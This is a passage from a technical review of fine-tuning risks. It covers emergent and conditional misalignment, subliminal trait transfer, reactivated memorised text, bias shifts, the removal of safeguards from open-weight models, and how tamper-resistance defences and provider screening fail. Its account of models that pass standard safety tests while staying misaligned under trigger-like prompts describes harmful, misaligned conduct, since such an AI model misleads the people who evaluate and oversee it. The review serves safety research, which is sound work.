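The second control now looks weaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then put the test questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for the plain questions. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both types of prompt, so the first control still holds.

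Emergent misalignment is also distinct from refusal loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong change in their answers, even though the same models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

### Training on bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones and are harder to spot. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment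 appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

Researchers repeated the experiment on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, because of failures in a few narrow areas, and became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. The loss of safety training therefore can't explain its misalignment.

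Reinforcement fine-tuning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became increasingly misaligned. In the supervised experiments, GPT-4o was trained on answers written by a model prompted to be wrong, and it might have picked up a malicious character from details of that text. But o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score for each one. This suggests that the broader misbehaviour drew on something the model already contained.

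### Misaligned personas

To look for that something, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler components, called features. For an activation $h$ it finds

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. Only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can then "steer" a model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations, $h' = h + c\,d_i$, without changing any weights.

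The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

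One proposed explanation is that pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad advice, making such a character more active raises the probability of that advice and so lowers the training loss. This also makes the character's other habits more likely to appear.

Later work supports and extends this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature made them give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that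 a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

Misaligned personas are probably only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features also become less active during training, and that reactivating them can realign the model. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking the responsible features during training reduced misalignment at first, but with longer training the misalignment returned through other directions in the same layer.

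On this evidence, emergent misalignment is mostly amplification. The fine-tuning data supply a narrow bad habit, and the broader character comes from pretraining.

### Whether further training reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

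However, the standard test can miss misalignment that remains after retraining. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour, after which it answered the test's eight questions almost perfectly. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the data that had made it misaligned, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

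Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more misalignment. With 90% insecure code and 10% good dialogue, misalignment on the plain questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the Python format, it rose to 25.0% and 43.3%, respectively. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

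A company that accidentally trains on some bad data will usually have good data in the mix too, so its model could easily pass a general safety test and still be misaligned on the company's own subject. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes, for example, would need to test it with prompts that look like those notes.

Rao and colleagues raise a different doubt about quick repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This suggests that anyone who reports a quick repair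 should check the length of the answers. The result does not overturn the GPT-4o experiments, because Rao and colleagues tested only one model, mainly on one subject.

### How large and how general is the effect?

Critics object that the rates are often low, that fine-tuning may simply damage the model, and that results depend on the model and on a few questions. The best evidence on these objections comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but good answers.

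Their measure is the share of the possible worsening that actually occurred. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Discrimination shift | Coherent answers | Capability score |
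|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.698 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.333 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.245 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.207 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.224 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.170 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.014 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The controls had shifts near zero, so neither fine-tuning in general nor leading test questions can explain the results. Damage to the model explains at most some of them. Ministral lost much of its capability and had the largest shift, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. But Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift and lost little capability. The scoring also excludes incoherent answers, although this leaves some models, such as Qwen3-8B, with scores based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative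 set of answers. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

The objection about models is stronger. The two most recently released models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, barely changed on average. This is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 changed little because its unusual architecture let their LoRA adapters reach the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Other training methods might affect it more. Gemma 4 still had a shift of 0.425 for deception, which would raise an initial rate of 60%, for example, to 77%. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

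The measured harm also depends on the choice of questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but a discrimination shift of 0.18. A model can therefore have a low rate on the usual test even though a behaviour that the test hardly covers has changed. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, however, results on the eight questions correlate well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84).

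The effect occurs in many models, but its size in a new one is hard to predict. The closed models in these experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the closed models that companies use now.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could at least find the bad code or bad advice in the dataset. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

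1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

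Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and that giving the teacher its trait moves its weights by a small amount $\delta_T$. On any set of prompts, its outputs change by about $J\delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by

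$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta_T$$

and the inner product of the two movements is

$$\delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards that change whenever the trait affects the outputs at all. The prompts can be about anything, including numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

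Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The direction was also specific to the model, as OLMo's version made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher.

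If transmission needs a shared starting model, the risk is much smaller. A company that trains a Qwen model on text from GPT-4.1 would face little risk, and an attacker would need to know which model the victim planned to fine-tune and to generate the data with that model. The risk would fall mainly on developers that train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones, and on customers who fine-tune a model on text from the same model.

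The teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting model, but transfer through sampled numbers is usually much weaker when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from many different teachers and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control model. For Pythia models with the same starting point, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

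The limit gave less protection when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model with the teacher did not consistently increase transfer. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and compatible tokenizers, so it is mainly a concern for developers and users of open-weight models.

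Transmission can also weaken or disappear when the system prompt or training method changes. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the best adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, though Tang and colleagues did in a much smaller model.

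Fine-tuning does add something here, because the student acquires the teacher's preference. But it can apparently only strengthen concepts that the student already represents well. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and could not steer a model to prefer four of them. None of those four preferences passed through the numbers either. Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, so it is less certain how easily a dangerous trait would pass.

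### Recall of memorised text

The clearest evidence for amplification comes from memorised books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

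Researchers generated 100 answers for each passage and measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within a matching run of at least five words in any answer. They did not count phrases that the summary had supplied. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. When they fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. For some books it reached 85–90%, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

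The average overstates the extent of the copying. About three quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and pooling 100 answers gives many chances for a match. But the copying was unmistakable for some books. Runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o's answers covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

Liu and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain and almost certainly in the pretraining data, extracted about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's did. Machine-written stories in the same task format extracted very little. The task alone was therefore not enough, and since none of these datasets contained *The Handmaid's Tale*, the text must have come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama-3.1-405B. The base model reproduced a lot of text and the instruction-tuned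 version almost none. Fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of it back, which shows that the developer's later training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

There is less evidence on private data. Liu and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that found a similar reactivation after fine-tuning on data containing personal information. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who fine-tuned production models to continue raw text and recovered memorised snippets of at least 50 tokens. If the same happens with medical records, the hospital's fine-tuning could cause the model to reproduce personal details from its pretraining data. It could also create a new harm if the model memorises details about the hospital's own patients that were not in its earlier training data.

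### Changes in social bias

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases. They studied BERT models, an older and much smaller type of language model that companies still use to classify text, so their result may not apply to current chat models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, including some social stereotypes, and concluded that they originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning influences them. Its tests of random variation in training covered only two base models and two instruction datasets.

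Domingues and colleagues provide the best measurements for newer models. Discrimination rose clearly in six of their eight models after training on deliberately bad data, but not in the two most recent models. Controls trained on good answers had average shifts near zero, which suggests that a company with a clean dataset faces less risk. Some of the increase could also come from the models becoming less capable, because the test compares each answer with a correct one.

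Fine-tuning can also be used to introduce a bias deliberately. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on innocuous-looking synthetic text, such as stories and code, gave models targeted social biases. These biases could persist without lowering scores on standard capability tests. This is closer to adding a harm than the BERT result is, although the paper does not establish the mechanism and covers only a few biases.

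None of these experiments shows how a current chat model's biases change when a bank or a hospital trains it on real, mostly accurate records. Such records can reflect unequal treatment. If doctors gave one group of patients less pain relief, for example, a model that learned to imitate their notes could repeat the pattern even though every note was accurate.

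## Deliberate removal of safeguards and the defences against it

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose training data for that purpose and start again if an attempt fails. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a handful of harmful examples could be enough. A hospital might also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on discharge notes, but a few safety examples may repair that damage.

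If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a defence defeats 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 40 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff who run a company's fine-tuning service can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but they can't see attempts made on a downloaded copy of the model.

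### Why cheaper fine-tuning raises hazards

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that the hazard from open-weight models grows as fine-tuning becomes cheaper and easier to share. They define hazard as the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. Risk also depends on how exposed and how vulnerable people are, which their paper does not address.

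Costs have fallen partly because of LoRA and quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Together they cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

Chan and colleagues consider small groups that already want to carry out an attack, for example with chemical weapons. Suppose group $i$ values an attack at $b_i$ and expects downsides of $c$, including the expense and the risk of arrest. The group goes ahead if $b_i > c$. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change $b_i$, because the group's motives don't depend on the price of computing. But if it lowers $c$, some groups that would have held back will go ahead.

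The argument depends on whether $c$ falls. A fine-tuned model could help the group through difficult steps, which would lower $c$. Defenders can also fine-tune models to monitor such groups or to find software flaws first, which raises $c$. Chan and colleagues judge that the first effect is larger, but say that the balance between attack and defence remains very uncertain. They also say that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical attacks, so their argument is mainly about later models.

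That reservation has since weakened. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper also estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months.

Chan and colleagues' second argument is that models developed by many people together are hard to oversee. People can pool their computers to train one model, or merge models that they fine-tuned separately, such as one fine-tuned for a language and one for a task. Most of them will have legitimate aims, but some of the resulting models will be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Such tests are slow, expensive and difficult to impose on developers who may be anonymous.

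Cheap fine-tuning also has benefits. It lets academics study how models work and volunteers adapt models to minority languages that no large company would serve. It may also keep control of AI from concentrating in a few wealthy organisations.

### The cost of removal and the number of modified models

Computing power is not much of an obstacle to removing safeguards, at least for smaller models. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is one of the most durable safeguards for open-weight models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing its effect in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes about 10 hours on one H200 graphics processor at $5 an hour, and an attacker who already has a suitable dataset.

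The dataset may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for a public collection of fairly harmless texts and test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This obstacle only affects attackers who need to teach a model new information. Removing refusals takes much less data, because the model can already produce the answers.

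Many people download a model that someone else has modified instead of training one themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The number added per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the ten most popular each had about 2.6 million or more, together making up at least 14% of all downloads of uncensored models. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models as violating its content policy.

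*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, 8,164 (66%) held compressed copies, and the rest held merged models and datasets. Deleting an original therefore achieves little if copies remain. The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that integrate or recommend such a model or use one by default. GPT-5 sorted the repositories, so some are probably in the wrong category.

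*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) gives a lower figure of about 7,000 models. The three counts cover different periods and use different definitions, and none measures harm. Some users probably want an uncensored model for fiction or security research. But Casper also reports that offenders who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline with little moderation.

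### Safeguards of a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps the weights on its own servers. It can therefore intervene when a customer signs up, when it receives the training data, when training ends, and while the customer uses the model.

At sign-up, the company can limit who may fine-tune and which models they may choose. Customer checks can exclude people who refuse to identify themselves or whom the company has already banned, but they cannot detect bad intentions behind an ordinary business account. Limiting the choice of models reduces the damage from undetected misuse, because a customer who trains an old, small model to stop refusing requests gets only the help that model can give.

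Screening the training data can catch plainly harmful examples, such as instructions for writing malware. It cannot reliably detect harm that doesn't show in the text, and the harmless instruction data that weakened refusals in earlier experiments would pass. Researchers have also evaded this kind of screening, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026). Screening can also flag legitimate data by mistake, because a hospital's notes on overdoses or a security firm's reports on malware can resemble harmful data.

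A safety test of the finished model can detect that it has stopped refusing harmful requests, whether the cause was deliberate or accidental. If the model complies with a fraction $q$ of harmful requests, the chance that a test of $n$ random harmful requests misses the problem is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 1\%$ and 300 requests, that chance is about 5%.

But the calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those the customer will send later. Dubiński and colleagues trained conditionally misaligned models, which misbehaved mostly when a prompt resembled their training data. A provider that tested such a model only with plain questions would probably approve it, and asking more plain questions would not help much.

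Monitoring the model in use addresses part of this problem, because the provider's filters check the customer's actual requests and the model's answers. They can block harmful exchanges that no test covered, but are less able to detect a harmful purpose behind requests that look ordinary. O'Brien and colleagues say that input filters can greatly reduce the success rate of prompt-based attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. A hospital may also object to a provider's staff reading its patients' summaries.

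The provider also controls the training code, so it can add safety examples to every job, remove the part of each update that works against safety, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these measures depend on central control of fine-tuning, so they cannot protect a model whose weights are public.

### Tamper-resistant training

The developer of an open-weight model has to build any lasting defence into the weights. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if undoing its safeguards takes a lot of further training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise. In slightly simplified form, let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of training steps that attack $A$ needs to bring a model with weights $\theta$ to a chosen level of harmful performance. The model's resistance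 to a whole family of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ is then

$$\tau^*(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

A model's resistance depends on the fastest attack that can remove its safeguards. If a developer tries 20 attacks and the quickest succeeds after 500 fine-tuning steps, the resistance is at most 500 steps, but an untried attack might need only 50.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR. During training, the developer simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copies still perform badly at dangerous tasks. In simplified form, training lowers

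$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A(\theta)$ are the weights after a simulated attack, $H$ measures dangerous ability, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The weakness is that the developer optimises an average over the attacks it can simulate, while an attacker looks for the single fastest one.

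The original tests used up to 26 attacks, each running for 500 steps by default. TAR's robustness varied when the attacks differed from those used in its training.

Other researchers found larger problems. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two earlier teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues then tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1.

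Every model's harmfulness rating exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. But the TAR version was also less capable before any attack, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Because the harmfulness rating also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from its lower capability.

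Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did much better against a deliberately weakened attack. A defence called Booster, which the researchers tuned against that attack, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore stop a half-hearted attempt. Most tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but early results for two models with 32 and 70 billion were no better.

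Independent researchers need to check the results that a defence's inventors report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

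### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining data

Defences applied after pretraining try to suppress what the model has already learned. Suppressed material can easily return, as novels did when models were fine-tuned on other books. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

O'Brien and colleagues worked with fairly harmless biology texts that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter searched every pretraining document for listed terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further review. The stricter version discarded all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of pretraining. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

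The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

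O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand, and 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the tokens used to pretrain the models. They think obtaining good training data may be the greater obstacle.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using the missing facts if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

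For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. The provider could keep sensitive facts in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as a vaccine research laboratory.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory procedure, but not to use abusive language or try to comply with a harmful request. Filtering therefore cannot replace trained refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one subject, using multiple-choice questions and models that were weaker than others of their size.

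Later work casts some doubt on the original result. When Rosati and colleagues changed the test, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one largely disappeared. They ran each condition only three times, with fewer than 300 steps per run, so this doesn't show how the models would compare over 10,000 steps. But it suggests that some of the measured resistance came from the way the original test worked. Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information about a subject from a model cannot, by itself, guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly.

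Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in ESM-2, a family of protein sequence models, by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the omitted proteins restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only $47 to $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging, but specialised biological models tend to be much smaller than frontier systems, and developers typically release their weights.

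A more recent method uses the discarded documents as well. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter medical documents out of the pretraining data and then use some of them to push the model away from medical knowledge while pretraining continues. An ordinary training step lowers the loss on the documents they keep. After every 50 such steps, they take one step that raises the loss on the removed documents:

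$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The table gives how many million tokens of medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. "Unlearning" suppresses the knowledge after pretraining.

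| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the fine-tuning needed by a factor of 20. It had little effect on general performance but reduced performance in biology somewhat more. The advantage grew with model size. However, the 2.09 million tokens needed are only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

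In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, filtering alone failed after about 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 305 million. Much of this gap probably comes from a difference in what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how well it answers difficult questions. A developer that claims resistance to a certain number of tokens should therefore say what the attacker had to achieve.

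Glarou and Jaggi tested their method themselves, on small models, with ordinary medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge. Given how other defences have fared, relying on it would be premature until other researchers have tried to break it.

### What companies offered in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses the safety practices of AI companies, recorded which models eight companies let outsiders fine-tune or download in late 2025.

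| Company | Leading model | Models in its fine-tuning service | Models with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro | Gemma family |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | Llama 4 Maverick |
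| xAI | Grok-4 | None listed | Grok 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None listed | Its leading models |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | None listed | GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | None listed | Qwen3 family |

Anthropic and OpenAI let customers fine-tune only older or smaller models, while Google also let them fine-tune its leading model. The institute notes that Anthropic's and Google's services had safety mitigations but does not describe them.

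The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the open-weight models, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI had adversarially fine-tuned before release. It may not have counted pretraining filters. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by mid-2025, but none had explained precisely what its filter removed or how well it worked.

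### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it told developers that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On July 2, it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

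OpenAI's public notice of May 8 gives no reason for the decision, but *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company attributes it to falling demand. The company says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention misuse or safety.

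Some customers still have other options. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's. In February, Microsoft had extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Customers can also switch to an open-weight model, but if they run it themselves, no provider screens their data or monitors how they use the fine-tuned model.

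## Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

A developer tests a foundation model before release, but the public often uses a version that someone else has since fine-tuned. For example, a hospital might write discharge summaries with a fine-tuned model that the developer has never tested. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy, the hospital can blame the original model and the developer can blame the fine-tuning.

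Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat every output as the joint product of the developer and whoever customised the model. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can give both versions the same input. If only the fine-tuned version leaves out a patient's allergy, for example, the customisation is probably at fault. This comparison only helps after something has gone wrong, so someone also has to be responsible for testing the model before patients depend on it.

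### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic).

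The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test: the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{orig}}$$

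A modifier whose changes exceed this threshold has to document only those changes and the training data used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

Further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines. The European Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. When a hospital uses a developer's paid fine-tuning service, the developer keeps the weights, so it might count as the modifier even though the hospital chose the data. In that case, the fine-tuning would not create a new model. If the hospital downloads the weights and trains them itself, it is clearly the modifier.

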